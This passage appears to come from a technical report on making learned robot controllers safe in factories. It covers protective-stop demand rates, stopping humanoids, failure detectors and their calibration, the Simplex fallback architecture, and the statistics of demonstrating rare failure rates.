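A learned component can help with safety in the meantime, as long as safety does not depend on it. One of the examples for case 2a is a machine tool with adequate guards and sensors, plus a learned system that sounds a warning when someone enters the danger zone. Ding and colleagues describe a robot that stops when its onboard laser sensor detects an obstacle, and they likewise leave this function out of their safety calculation. Mattiuzzo and colleagues set aside how such a warning might change operators' behaviour,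 but this could matter a lot. Workers who have heard the alarm many times may stop looking before they step in, which would make the machine less safe when the alarm fails to sound.

### How often a guard has to work

Even in case 0, Mattiuzzo and colleagues apply the condition they set for the laser cutting machine: the learned strategy must not trigger a protective function more often than assumed in the risk assessment. How often the function is triggered is called the demand rate. If the palletising robot learns to build loads close to the weight limit, it will trigger the check on that limit more often, even though it learns nothing about the check itself.

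Some demands end in injury even if all the equipment works, for instance because a worker lunges faster than 1.6 metres per second. If the chance of this is *p* per demand and there are *D* demands a year, the expected number of injuries a year is *pD*. If *p* is one in 100,000 and there is one demand an hour over 4,000 working hours a year, *pD* is 0.04, or one injury every 25 years. If a new version of the policy moves towards the worker ten times as often, the expected rate rises to one injury every two and a half years.

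More demands also wear out equipment such as contactors, which last for a certain number of switching operations, so ten times as many stops wear them out ten times as fast. The required performance level can also change, because the usual method for choosing it depends partly on how often people are exposed to the hazard. Operators also have a reason to switch the scanner off if the cell stops every few minutes.

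Demands on the protective function also come from other robots and driverless vehicles that enter an arm's workspace to bring parts. A scanner that can't distinguish them from people will stop the arm for them.

A demand rate is easy to measure. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends reporting how often a robot uses its fallback behaviours alongside its collision rate, because a robot that stays safe only by constantly stopping isn't useful. A safety engineer could use the same count to check whether the rate assumed in the risk assessment still holds. In the bin-picking cell, the safety controller could log every protective stop, and the engineer could compare the weekly total with the assumed one after each software update.

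### Dangerous loads and missing sensors

The separation formula assumes that the danger ends when the arm stops, but many tools stay dangerous for longer. If a grinding wheel takes five seconds to run down, a person can walk eight metres before it stops, so its stopping time matters far more than the arm's.

It also isn't true of a part that leaves the gripper. Suppose the policy opens the gripper one metre above the floor, while it is moving at 1.0 metre per second, just as the worker reaches the 1.09-metre boundary. The bracket takes 0.45 seconds to fall and travels 45 centimetres, while the worker walks 72 centimetres towards it. Together they cover 1.17 metres, but the calculation allowed for only 0.89 metres plus margins. The bracket could therefore land on the worker's foot even if the protective stop worked correctly.

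Engineers can enlarge the distance to cover such cases, or put up a solid fence. But they left out the fence so that the worker could refill the bin beside a moving arm, and either change would prevent that.

A camera and a neural network may be the only practical way for the cell to detect which way a bracket's sharp edge points, since neither a fence nor a larger distance helps with that. This partly supports NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for robots and argues that traditional safety methods fail once robots leave their cages, and that "AI-driven safety is the key". EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. Even if only a network can detect a hazard, it may not be reliable enough to protect people. Engineers therefore have to assume that the edge always points at the worker until somebody can show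 that the network is reliable enough.

### When stopping is unsafe

This approach depends on the machine having a safe state to stop in. The standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways of stopping a machine. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

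An emergency stop generally has to be category 0 or 1. According to *Physical AI*, the standard makes an exception if keeping the power on prevents a further hazard and the machine monitors its own standstill. For example, if the power is cut while a vacuum gripper is holding a heavy casting above the bench, the brakes may hold the arm still while the casting drops. A gripper that a spring closes when the power fails would solve this. ISO 10218 now also requires a "normal stop", which should not drop the load, for occasions such as the end of a shift.

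A walking humanoid has no such mechanical remedy. It stays upright only because its controller keeps moving its joints, so it falls over if someone cuts the power. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, because machine-safety standards largely assume that a machine without power is harmless.

To find where certification breaks down, researchers built an otherwise conventional cell around a Unitree G1, a small humanoid that carried cubes along a conveyor. The workspace measured 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across its open side. A certified safety controller evaluated the curtain's signal and sent a stop command by radio. Up to that point, engineers can calculate failure rates as they would for any machine. The stop then depends on a balancing policy running on an ordinary computer, in place of the two contactors in the Siemens circuit. Nobody knows how often that policy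 fails dangerously, so engineers cannot calculate a performance level for the complete stop.

The policy also makes the stop slow. If the robot has one foot in the air, it has to put that foot down before it can stand still, and stopping too abruptly could make it fall. Ding and colleagues measured 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for the stopping motion and put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, assuming normal radio delay. With the longest delay the safety system allows before it stops the robot anyway, their numbers add up to nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walks about two metres in that time, more than the workspace's shorter side, and the robot may be walking towards the person.

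In twelve trials, Ding and colleagues cut the communication in four different ways, and the robot came to a balanced standstill every time. This is encouraging, but twelve successes can't rule out a fall rate of one in fifty stops.

### From which states can a humanoid stop?

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, examined the emergency stop itself. Their G1 humanoid picked up an object at a conveyor, carried it away and put it down. The stop was a trained policy that brought the robot to a standing posture with its arms in a fixed position. In simulation, they triggered it at moments spread evenly over the task, and about 28% of the stops ended in a collision or a fall. In a typical failure, the legs stayed in place and the upper body hit something as it moved to the fixed posture.

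A stop that works well in the middle of a room can be dangerous beside a conveyor. Sun and colleagues trained a second network to recognise the states from which the stop would fail, so that the robot could stop before entering them. At its most cautious setting, the network recognised 99.4% of the unsafe states in simulation but only 62% of the safe ones. On states recorded from the real robot, with outcomes still taken from simulation, it recognised 94% of the unsafe states and 70% of the safe ones. In simulations with higher ground friction, it recognised only 75% of the unsafe states, because the robot tripped in ways missing from the training data.

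They argue that a detection rate above 99% fulfils the requirements of SIL 2, but this is wrong for a robot in regular use. In machinery, SIL 2 means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If someone stops the robot once an hour, and if 28% of moments are unsafe and the network misses 0.6% of those, about 1.7 stops will fail in a thousand hours, which is some 1,700 times the limit. A 99% success rate can correspond to SIL 2 only for functions needed about once a year or less, and even then the developers would have to meet the requirements for design and software.

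Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, by the chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, proposes relying less on full stops. A humanoid could slow down, take another route or pause, depending on its balance and on how many people are nearby. This would reduce the number of dangerous stops. But the safety system would have to evaluate the robot's balance and surroundings, and certifying that evaluation is much harder than certifying two contactors.

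### Standards for robots that balance

As of December 2026, no published ISO safety standard covers humanoids in factories. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial settings. ISO lists the planned standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft out for consultation. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. A second part, on installing these robots in a workplace, is planned.

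Work on the standard began in July 2025 with a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. Humanoids are arriving sooner, and Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a projection of more than 50,000 shipped in 2026 alone.

China is moving faster on national standards. Its market regulator has approved six for humanoids, including technical requirements for perceiving the environment, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a government draft calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, on topics from testing to safety governance. Perception standards alone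 won't provide the missing failure rate for a balancing policy.

The ISO draft also excludes inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids. A humanoid could therefore meet the finished standard and still have no agreed safety requirements for carrying a bucket of acid, even though a fall with that load would be especially dangerous.

### Approved ways to end an action

If no single stop is safe everywhere, engineers can define several. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) proposed in November that automation teams specify approved exit states, the conditions a robot must end up in when it loses permission to continue. Gill-Lakhowal reasons that stopping a physical action halfway can create a new risk. Existing arrangements may already define some exits, such as a valve's set position for power failures or the stopping and holding states in PackML, a standard scheme for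 packaging machines. Gill-Lakhowal recommends checking whether these cover everything the robot does.

For the bin-picking cell, such a list might look like this.

| Situation | Risk of simply cutting the power | Possible approved exit |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper empty, nothing nearby | Little | Stop on the spot |
| Gripper holding a bracket above the bench | Bracket may drop | Stop with the gripper closed, then set the bracket down once the worker has left |
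| Gripper pulling at a tangled bracket | Bracket may spring loose | Relax the pull, then stop |
| Arm pressing a hand against the bin | Hand stays trapped | Back away a few centimetres, then stop |

This list is another kind of definition in advance. It is short because only a few situations in this cell call for different exits. The policy's output doesn't indicate which situation the robot is in, so the safety controller has to infer this from the gripper's pressure, the load on the joints and similar measurements. These measurements then become part of the safety function and need a performance level too. For a general-purpose robot that pours liquids or carries trays of glasses on request, the list would soon grow long, and some of its entries would need sensors that don't exist in certified form.

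Losing permission is also different from being in danger. If a robot is doing something safe that its operator no longer wants, it has time to finish placing the bracket. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) likewise separates withdrawing a robot's authority from physically stopping it, and reserves an unconditional response for events such as a collision, excessive force or a sudden move into a prohibited area.

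Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing the exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. Engineers should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors. But random timing alone can miss the worst moments. If the gripper pulls at a tangled bracket for 0.2 seconds of a five-second pick, only about 4% of random tests will catch it pulling, so engineers should also trigger some tests at that point.

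## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and switching to a fallback controller

An approved exit protects people only if something triggers it in time. In the bin-picking cell, the laser scanner triggers a stop when the worker comes too close, but it doesn't react when oily brackets arrive or someone knocks the camera, and the policy keeps producing motions in these conditions. Engineers can therefore add a monitor that estimates whether the policy is still reliable and a simple, assured fallback controller that takes over when it isn't.

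### The operating domain on paper and in the data

A robot's operating domain is the written description of the conditions in which its makers intend it to work. The table compares a possible description for the bin-picking cell with what 400 recorded picks might contain.

| Condition | Written operating domain | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Dry steel brackets | Brackets from one supplier |
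| Light | 300 to 1,000 lux | Ceiling lights at about 500 lux |
| Bin | Any fill level | Mostly full |
| Camera | Within two centimetres of its marked position | One exact position |
| Worker | Anyone wearing gloves | Two people, both in black gloves |
| Floor behind the bin | Not mentioned | Grey |

The description uses ranges because people can check them, but each recorded pick shows only one combination of conditions. Even if each of these six conditions had only three levels, there would be 3⁶ = 729 combinations, more than the number of recorded picks. The policy may therefore fail even when every condition is well within its range, for instance when the light is dim and the bin is nearly empty. It may also work well when conditions are outside those ranges.

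Kim and colleagues recorded 180 demonstrations of cable insertion on their motor line, with the motor in varying positions, and 36 of soldering. The motor was still sometimes in positions that were missing from the data, and in those positions the first policies couldn't guide the cable or the soldering iron to the hole.

An ordinary program can check some of the conditions in the written domain. After their production run, Kim and colleagues added a check that stops the cell when the average brightness of the camera image leaves its normal range. But no simple measurement detects every way a scene might differ from the training data.

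### Distance from the training data

One kind of detector compares each new scene with the recorded ones. Comparing pixels works badly, since a small camera shift changes all of them, so the detector uses an embedding, a list of numbers that the network computes internally to summarise what it has received. If *e* is the embedding of the new scene and *e*ᵢ are those of the training scenes, the simplest score is the distance to the nearest one:

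score = minᵢ ‖*e* − *e*ᵢ‖.

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) tested such a detector on OpenVLA with 500 ordinary starting scenes and 1,400 altered in one of seven ways. The detector gave an altered scene a higher score than an ordinary one in about 82% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on examples of the alterations reached 95%. That comparison favors the classifier, because nobody has examples of a change that hasn't happened yet. Even with this advantage, the classifier caught only 61% of scenes with rearranged objects at its chosen threshold.

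A robot can still succeed in an unfamiliar scene. OpenVLA succeeded in 751 of the 1,400 altered runs. It failed in 77.5% of the runs where the camera was moved but in only 27.5% of those where objects were rearranged. A robot that stopped for every unfamiliar scene would therefore abandon many tasks it could have finished.

### Disagreement

Developers can also train several networks on the same data, each from a different random start. The networks usually give similar outputs for familiar images because training has taught them all to give the same answers. For an image of an oily bracket, their outputs may differ, and the monitor can treat a large spread as a warning.

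The networks may also all be wrong in the same way. If three networks each make a mistake on 1% of images, and their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong together on one image in a million. But networks trained on the same data are affected by the same gaps in it, so all three could be wrong together on close to 1% of images.

Running several copies of a large policy takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually sample several actions from one policy and measure how much they differ. In *SAFE* (2025), which compares many detectors for vision-language-action models, sampling ten actions instead of one made π0 take about 1.5 times as long and a related policy 2.2 times as long. The sampled actions can also differ when nothing is wrong. If two brackets are equally easy to grasp, half the samples may go left and half right, although either motion would succeed.

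### Learned predictors of failure

A third approach is to train a small network to predict failure directly. *SAFE* found that a policy's internal embeddings from failing runs tended to cluster together, even when the tasks were different. It then trained a detector on successful and failed runs of many tasks to read these embeddings and output a failure score at each step.

On simulated tasks that were not in its training data, the *SAFE* detector gave the failed run a higher failure score than the successful one in 78% of pairs. The best method based on distance reached 74%, and the best based on disagreement among ten sampled actions reached 71%. An alarm at any point in a run counts toward these figures, even if it comes too late. In one run on a real robot, *SAFE*'s alarm came after the object had slipped out of the gripper.

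Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, counted only alarms raised no later than the start of the failure. Their detector, VLA-TuG, trains on the portion of each failed run before that moment, so that it learns to recognize what precedes a failure such as a dropped part. The table gives the percentage of failures that each detector caught in time, averaged over permitted false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random would score at most 20%.

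| Detector | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new kind of skill | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 67.8 | 39.0 | 47.6 | 25.8 |
| *SAFE* (recurrent version) | 62.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 25.1 |
| Distance in embedding space (Mahalanobis) | 71.2 | 15.9 | 43.0 | 19.6 |

The distance method did best on familiar simulated tasks but did worse than chance on new skills. Learned predictors transfer better, but on a real robot with a new task, even the best one was only slightly better than random alarms.

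### Calibrating the alarm

A failure score needs a threshold. Conformal calibration sets one from recorded runs, without assumptions about how the detector works or how its scores are distributed. For the bin-picking cell, it could go like this:

1. The engineers choose the share of successful picks that may trigger an alarm, α, for example 5%.
2. They record *n* = 99 successful picks that played no part in training the detector.
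3. For each pick, they note the highest score the detector gave at any moment.
4. They sort these 99 values and use the 95th smallest as the threshold. In general, it is the value in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The next successful pick adds a 100th value. If conditions haven't changed, this value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the five highest, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

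Using the highest score of each pick matters because the detector checks the robot many times. Zhu and colleagues tested a fixed threshold that did not account for these repeated checks. The detector flagged 12.5% of successful runs when they looked only at the score after 60 actions, and 50.7% when they counted every run whose score had crossed the threshold at any point up to then. The share of failures it caught rose much less, from 70.7% to 83.5%.

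*SAFE* and *FailureSpot* (2026) let the threshold vary during a task, since a normal score may rise and fall as the arm moves. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses two scores and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold. Two scores that each flag 5% of successful runs could together flag up to 10%, so developers have to account for the combined rate when they choose α.

Conformal calibration in this form does not show how many failures the detector will catch. A detector that outputs random numbers would also have a false-alarm rate of 5% if it were calibrated this way. The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 picks the engineers might have recorded, and an unlucky set can give a threshold with a higher false-alarm rate.

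Podolinsky and colleagues therefore calibrate on failed runs as well. They look for a threshold with which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

false-alarm rate ≤ α and share of failures caught in time ≥ β.

The procedure tests candidate thresholds statistically and returns none if no candidate passes. With δ = 0.1, it found no acceptable threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the target. This result is useful because engineers learn that the detector isn't good enough before they install it. When the procedure found a threshold, both limits held on familiar tasks every time. A standard conformal threshold stayed within its false-alarm limit in only 57 to 71% of experiments.

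Both methods assume exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new runs is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. With the oily brackets, even successful picks may score higher than they did with dry ones, and the false-alarm rate could jump from 5% to 40%. A new kind of failure could also produce low scores and go unnoticed. On unfamiliar tasks, the joint method's false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of the experiments that had a threshold, and the standard method's held in at most 21%. Although these percentages come from few experiments, it is clear that the guarantee does not extend to the unfamiliar conditions for which engineers mainly install the monitor.

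### Rare events and false alarms

Even a detector that keeps to its error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 cycle in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million cycles, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary cycles. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%,

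or fewer than 1 in 100. With *p* for the share of unfamiliar cycles, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

share of real alarms = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

At 720 picks an hour, the bin-picking cell would have about seven false alarms an hour and one real alarm every 15 hours. If the fallback takes 20 seconds to put the bracket down and start again, the false alarms reduce production by about 4%. If the worker has to inspect the bin after every alarm, they will probably stop looking carefully long before a real alarm occurs.

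For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Conformal calibration on *n* successful picks can't set a rate below 1/(*n* + 1), so the engineers would need at least 10,500 picks. The cell could record that many in 15 hours, but that short a run with one batch of brackets wouldn't represent a year of production. The higher threshold needed to reach that rate would also catch fewer real cases.

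Published tests can make alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in a factory. For *SAFE*'s real-robot tests, researchers collected 30 failed and 30 successful runs of each task. If a detector catches 70% of failures and also flags 30% of successes, 70% of its alarms are real when half the runs fail. When one run in 10,000 fails, it produces about 4,300 false alarms for each real one.

Missed cases can be dangerous, whereas false alarms are mostly an expense. The detector in the example misses 5% of unfamiliar cycles, or about 14 a year at 4,000 hours of operation. Most of these may be harmless, but the cell's design can't rely on the monitor to catch every one.

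### The Simplex architecture

In a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a general way to use a controller that nobody can verify. His Simplex architecture has a complex controller that normally runs the system, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and decision logic that switches between them. According to Foo's slide summary of the article, which has the same title, Sha already listed neural networks among the technologies for the complex controller.

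In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting task. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They run the fast program, prevent it from adding or deleting entries, and quickly check that its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting. The result is always correct, even if a person does the unverified sorting instead of a program.

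A robot's decision logic checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the robot safe after a grasp, because there is no specification of a correct grasp to check against. The fallback's recovery region is the set of states from which it can keep the robot safe. Like a safety filter, the decision logic has to act at the edge of this region, before the robot reaches a forbidden state.

Suppose the gripper moves sideways between two walls of the bin, each 10 centimetres from the centre line. Its offset from the centre is *x* and its speed is *v*. The fallback pulls it back with an acceleration of −25*x* − *cv*, like a spring with a damper, where *c* is positive. Consider

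*V* = *v*²/2 + 25*x*²/2.

Under the fallback, *V* changes at the rate −*cv*², so it never increases. If the gripper starts with *V* ≤ 0.125, it can never get past 10 centimetres, because *V* would then be larger than 0.125. Written another way, the recovery region is the ellipse

(*x*/0.1)² + (*v*/0.5)² ≤ 1,

with *x* in metres and *v* in metres per second. Eight centimetres from the centre, the gripper may move at up to 0.3 metres per second.

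The decision logic must also allow for the time until its next check. Suppose it checks 100 times a second and the policy can accelerate the gripper towards the wall at 5 metres per second squared. At eight centimetres and 0.3 metres per second, the left side of the formula could reach 1.18 by the next check, which would put the state outside the ellipse, so the logic must switch to the fallback controller now. At 0.2 metres per second, it could reach only 0.93, so the policy may continue.

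For systems like this one, standard software can find the largest ellipse that fits inside the permitted states. Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, mathematical proofs that a system can't cross a boundary, to find recovery regions for systems that also switch between modes. Safety filters built on a backup manoeuvre use the same idea, although many other filters adjust individual commands and leave the policy in control.

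Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its sophisticated flight software normally controls the aircraft, and a secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which engineers understood well after 25 years of use. The aircraft should stay within states where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

Another option would be to build three complex controllers and let them vote. Sha's article uses a simple model, summarised by Foo, to explain why this can be a poor use of a fixed amount of development effort. In the model, a program with complexity 1 and development effort *E* has a reliability of e^(−1/*E*). With *E* = 10, one program is 90% reliable. If three teams each get a third of that effort, each team's program is 74% reliable, and a majority vote among the three is right only 83% of the time, even if their faults are independent. Foo adds that no method can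 assure this independence. The formula is only an assumption about how effort reduces faults, but it illustrates why a simple, well-tested core may be a better use of the effort.

Sha also requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex controller can't corrupt or delay the fallback. If the bin-picking policy and its fallback share a computer, the policy could disable both by using up all the memory.

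### What should trigger the switch?

The recovery-region check needs only the gripper's position and speed, so it works the same way for dry brackets, oily brackets and bare hands. It still protects the bin walls when the monitor misses an unfamiliar scene. An alarm from the monitor can trigger the switch to the fallback controller earlier, while the arm still has plenty of room. But position and speed don't show whether a weak bracket is in the tray for strong ones, so the cell depends on the learned monitor or a scale to detect that hazard.

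Uncertain measurements can also be a reason to switch. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a laboratory where small cars, located by an overhead vision system, sometimes collided. Crenshaw rebuilt the vision system using Simplex. The new system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time and gave its confidence in each location, and cars stopped when their location was too uncertain.

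Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers both kinds of trigger. An alarm that hands control to a fallback belongs under its subclause on "detection mechanisms for switching", while a speed limiter or safety filter belongs under the one on a supervision function that keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. The check on the recovery region combines detection and supervision. Several networks that check one another would fit under a further subclause on redundancy, ensembles and diversity.

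Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the policy. If the fallback puts an oily bracket back in the bin and the policy immediately resumes, the robot will encounter the same bracket again. The cell could skip that bracket, or wait for the worker after a second alarm.

### A learned monitor on a factory floor

Kim and colleagues' study from April 2026 is one of the few tests of a learned safety monitor in real production. On their motor line in Pohang, South Korea, a laser sensor measured the space around two robot arms. A neural network divided this space into five-centimetre cubes and estimated ten times a second which of them contained something other than the robot. A fixed rule stopped the arms if more than 0.1% of the working area was occupied. It slowed them to 70% of normal speed if only the surrounding zone, which extended 30 to 60 centimetres beyond the table, was occupied.

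The monitor was active during the 108-motor run, in which only two cable operations failed. Kim and colleagues don't report the number of safety stops, but their other figures indicate how much the monitor slowed production. The run took 172 seconds per motor, about 8% more than the 159 seconds it took without safety pauses and slowdowns. They also replayed recordings from ten motors and estimated that the monitor added 9% to production time, while a conventional rule that stopped the arms whenever anything came within 20 centimetres of the table would have added 23%. The run's total time excludes three longer pauses, one because a solder feeder jammed and two because the operator forgot to load cables.

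There is less evidence on how well the monitor detects people. Kim and colleagues trained the network on simulated boxes moving at random and less than eight minutes of real recordings with nobody present, so the training data included no laser measurements of a real person. A worker came to the cell every 12 to 15 minutes, or about 20 to 25 times during the run, which is too few to establish how often the monitor misses someone. Kim and colleagues call it a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

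They also calculated that, at the reduced speed, the faster arm would carry up to 0.295 joules, which is below the 0.49-joule limit for a hand but well above the 0.11-joule limit for a face. They considered contact with the face unlikely because the arms work below head height. One of the arms holds a soldering iron, but the calculation assumes blunt contact with a body part that can move away.

After the run, they added detectors for production faults and tested them by causing each fault deliberately. The table shows some of the results.

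| Fault | How the cell detects it | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lighting | Average image brightness | 100% |
| Solder feeder fault | Error signal from the feeder | 100% |
| Foreign object or misplaced motor | Vision-language model | 98.3% |
| Missing or wrong cable | Comparison with images of correctly loaded cables | 96.7% |
| Failed solder joint | Reused check for cable insertion | 78% |

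The two simplest checks caught every fault. The rates come from 60 trials that mixed faulty and normal conditions, so they don't separate missed faults from false alarms. In both failures during the run, a vibrating cable had briefly looked fully inserted, so the cell now also waits until the insertion check has signalled success continuously for half a second.

### Assuring a monitor that is itself learned

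A learned monitor has the same weakness as the policy it monitors, since nobody can list in advance the scenes in which it will be wrong. A second learned monitor would need assurance too. The policy and its monitor may also fail together, especially if the monitor uses the policy's embeddings, as VLA-TuG and *SAFE* do. If the policy's embeddings of a glove and a bracket are nearly the same, the monitor has little information to tell them apart.

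Developers also have to retrain and recalibrate such a monitor after each policy update, because the update changes the embeddings. Podolinsky and colleagues need only 6.8 seconds to retrain theirs, but developers still need new recordings of successes and failures, with the failures labelled. Podolinsky and colleagues used a language model, Gemini, to mark when each failure began, so their figures for timely alarms depend partly on another learned system's labels.

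The rule that acts on the monitor's output can be wrong even when the network works well. *Monitoring RAS operation*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, gives practical guidance for a camera system that detects people near a robot. They discard any detection below a confidence threshold, for example 80%. This is reasonable for sorting photographs, but in a robot cell the system would ignore a person it detected with 70% confidence. Wang and colleagues expect later video images to make up for missed detections, but that won't happen if the same glove or shadow confuses the network in every image. They also warn against using the system as a robot's only protection.

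Engineers can avoid most of this problem by letting the learned monitor request a stop but never cancel one. If the monitor misses something in the bin-picking cell, the scanner still protects the worker.

Kim and colleagues' monitor instead let the arms keep moving in some situations where the conventional rule would have stopped them. The arms lost 9% of production time with the monitor, and would have lost 23% under that rule. They can also stop when they detect a collision, but only after touching someone. Until then, the extra production depends on the network correctly detecting that nobody is in the way.

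## What testing can show about rare failures

Even if Kim and colleagues' monitor detected the worker on all of about 25 visits to their production cell, that would be weak evidence that it rarely fails. A monitor that misses one visit in nine still has about a 5% chance of detecting the worker on all 25. Engineers need far more tests to show that a dangerous failure is rare, and they can calculate how many.

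### From faultless trials to a failure rate

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction *p* of trials, independently each time. The chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a faultless run leaves open, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a robot completes 50 trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 5.8%, because a robot with a higher rate would pass all 50 trials less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is actually that low also depends on what the engineers knew about the robot beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

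For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The formula therefore simplifies to

*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

which statisticians call the rule of three. For Ding and colleagues' humanoid, which came to a balanced standstill in all 12 trials, the exact formula leaves a failure rate of up to 22%. Engineers who accept less confidence need fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 faultless episodes show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, while 95% confidence takes 59.

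For a robot that works continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of trials. If failures occur at a constant average rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). A test of *t* hours without a failure therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above about 3/*t* per hour.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Faultless hours needed | One robot, day and night | 100 robots |
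|---|---|---|---|
| Less than one failure per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| Less than one per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| Less than one per million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| Less than one per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 34 years |

If the robot fails once during the test, the 3 million hours in the third row become 4.7 million.

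Butler and Finelli made this argument about aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years. Software doesn't wear out, but they still treated its failures as random because its inputs come from the outside world, and only some of them trigger a fault that was there from the start. The same reasoning applies to a frozen policy, whose errors depend on which scenes the camera records.

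Butler and Finelli used "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one per 10 million hours. One failure per million hours is only "moderate" on their scale. A manufacturer with 1,000 identical arms in service could collect 3 million hours of operation in about four months, but it would first have to put all those arms next to people.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by starting with an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate. If every rate is equally plausible at first, then after *t*₀ faultless hours the chance of another *t* faultless hours is

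*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

A robot that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. An engineer who expects it to run for a million hours must base nearly all of that confidence on something other than this test. Some later readers thought the paper set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never proposed one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical.

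### What carries over from performance levels

One failure per million hours is the upper end of PL d. This range covers dangerous failures of a safety function, such as a contactor that welds shut, and engineers calculate their rate from failure data for the parts. Someone could therefore object that the range was never meant for a learned policy. Mattiuzzo and colleagues explain that machine safety has assumed random faults only in hardware and has treated every software fault as systematic, a division they consider untenable for most machine-learning methods.

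The objection is right about what a performance level means. A policy that drops a bracket has not caused a dangerous failure of a safety function if a certified stop still protects the worker. A policy would not earn PL d just by running for 3 million hours without an accident, because the level also includes requirements for design and software. A contactor's failure rate is useful in any factory that switches it about as often, but a policy's error rate may change with the brackets or the light.

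The arithmetic still applies, because it requires only a steady average failure rate, whatever the cause. The target also still applies if a learned component performs the safety function, such as a network that has to recognise a sharp edge, because the worker needs the same protection whether a relay or a network fails. Statistical testing of software is not new in functional safety. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends it, most strongly at SIL 4, but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

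A policy's reliability target can be much lower if a conventional function protects people from its errors. Suppose the policy makes a motion that would injure the worker once in 1,000 hours, and the protective stop fails in one of 1,000 such cases. If the two failures are independent, the worker is injured once in a million hours, but the policy itself only has to be shown to fail no more than once in 1,000 hours, which takes 3,000 faultless hours. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing systems so that nobody has to rely on extremely dependable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines that never allowed engineers to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Showing a failure rate that low takes about 30,000 faultless demands.

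The assumption that two components fail independently needs its own evidence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Tests may not reveal this dependence. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that they should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. A laser scanner and a camera-based policy have less in common than two programs written to one specification, but a dip in the power supply could still affect both.

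### Getting more from each test

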